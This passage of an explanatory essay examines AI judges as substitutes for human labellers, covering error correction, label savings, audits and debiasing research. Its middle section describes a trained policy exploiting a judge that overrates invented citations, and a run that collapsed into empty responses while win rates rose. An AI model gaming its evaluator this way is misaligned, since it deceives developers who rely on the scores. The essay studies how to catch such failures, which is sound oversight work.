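Without correction, an AI judge can rank models in the wrong order. Suppose the judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. One model gets the same 80 right and ten more, and another gets the same 80 right and fifteen more. On the 20 questions the judge gets wrong, it marks right answers wrong and wrong answers right, so it gives the weaker model 90% and the stronger one 85%.

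Dorner and colleagues estimated the possible savings on MMLU and on a benchmark of chatbot answers, and most were below twofold, often well below. With yes-or-no verdicts, the only exceptions were strong judges evaluating the much weaker Llama-2-7B. Judges that gave probabilities did better, and the savings from one slightly exceeded twofold when it evaluated a model a few points less accurate than itself. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model could give up to fourfold savings. Larger savings are also possible when judging is much easier than doing the task.

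The theorem concerns evaluation, so it doesn't limit how many labels AI judges can save in training. Training mainly requires knowing which responses are better, and a judge can be too generous on average and still rank responses well. Lee and colleagues trained good policies with no human labels. Researchers have begun to study similar corrections for training. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026), recent work combines many biased AI labels with a few good human ones, with guarantees that the result recovers people's preferences under certain conditions. Unlike evaluation, though, training changes the responses that the judge has to score, so a correlation measured beforehand may not last.

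### Mistakes that the judge and the policy share

The main objection to replacing people is that nobody may notice when the judge is wrong. Suppose a judge overrates answers that cite invented sources, and 1% of the policy's answers do so at first. Training rewards those answers until 40% cite invented sources, and the judge's scores rise the whole time. Oh and colleagues caught the run that ended in empty responses only because they looked beyond the win rate.

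A second judge, like a second human labeller, helps only if it makes different mistakes. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) tests judges from a single model family but notes that earlier work has found biases in the same direction across several families. (Even this critical study relied heavily on a model for its reference scores. Human experts scored only 15 of its 54 code-quality cases, and a model calibrated against them labelled the other 39.)

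People can audit the current policy by checking random samples of its answers. If 5% of the answers have a visible fault, 60 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The audits have to continue because the policy keeps changing, but 300 checks at each of 50 stages would take only 15,000 human calls and cost $30,000 at $2 each. Audits work well against exploitation that becomes common, but much less well against rare failures, since by the $3/n$ rule even 300 clean checks rule out only rates above about 1%. They also fail if the auditors make the same mistake as the judge.

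In *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), an AI judge reviews its first verdict for a particular bias and then decides again. This gave the highest accuracy for most combinations of model and bias. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model tested, was already more than 95% accurate on three of the seven biases without any help. But someone has to name the bias beforehand, so the method can't correct one that nobody has recognised.

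It can also be unclear whether a judge's preference is a bias. Judges often favour long answers, and one way to correct for this is to subtract the effect of length. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that this correction lowered success at finding the best summaries in one dataset from 0.52 to 0.43, because the people who scored them also tended to prefer longer ones. The correction helped on a dataset where people didn't share the judge's preference. A developer needs human labels to find out which case applies.

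Judges that run programs or perform other explicit checks should share fewer of the policy's mistakes, because part of each verdict doesn't depend on a model's judgment. These checks can still miss errors, as automatic tests do.

An AI judge has less room for error on narrow tasks, where it applies clear rules to familiar cases, as in the online retailer's system. Open-ended tasks lack this advantage. *EuroExec* (2026), which compares AI models with experts on business decisions, found that human evaluation was the best method for such tasks. The one AI judge it tested showed the biases that earlier studies had described.

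The three replies work best together, because regular audits can show whether a better judge or a narrower task has reduced the errors, though none of them removes the need for people.

### The human calls that remain

People still have to decide what the judge should look for. Bai and colleagues chose their ten or so principles in a fairly ad hoc way for research, and they recommend that a wider group develop the principles for real systems. A few sentences can affect millions of machine labels, so an hour spent writing a principle may matter more than an hour spent labelling. Query counts omit that hour, though, because writing a principle isn't answering a query.

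Validating a judge takes human queries. Xu and colleagues recommend having people check a sample of the easy labels, less than 0.1% of the dataset, before training to make sure the AI labels aren't badly wrong. The 4,000 examples that Lee and colleagues used for one task would cost $8,000 at $2 each, or $400,000 at an expert price of $100 each. The developer may have to repeat this work for each new kind of task, and sometimes for each new model. That can become impossible for evaluations like *EuroExec* once the original experts are no longer available.

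The cases still sent to people are the disputed ones, which will often be harder than average for people too. *The Differential Reasoning Router* treats human review as correct but notes that reviewers may disagree, especially about subjective rules. If a router sends 6% of cases to people and one answer settles each case, it needs 94% fewer human calls than labeling every case once. If each of those cases needs a panel of five, the reduction is 70%.
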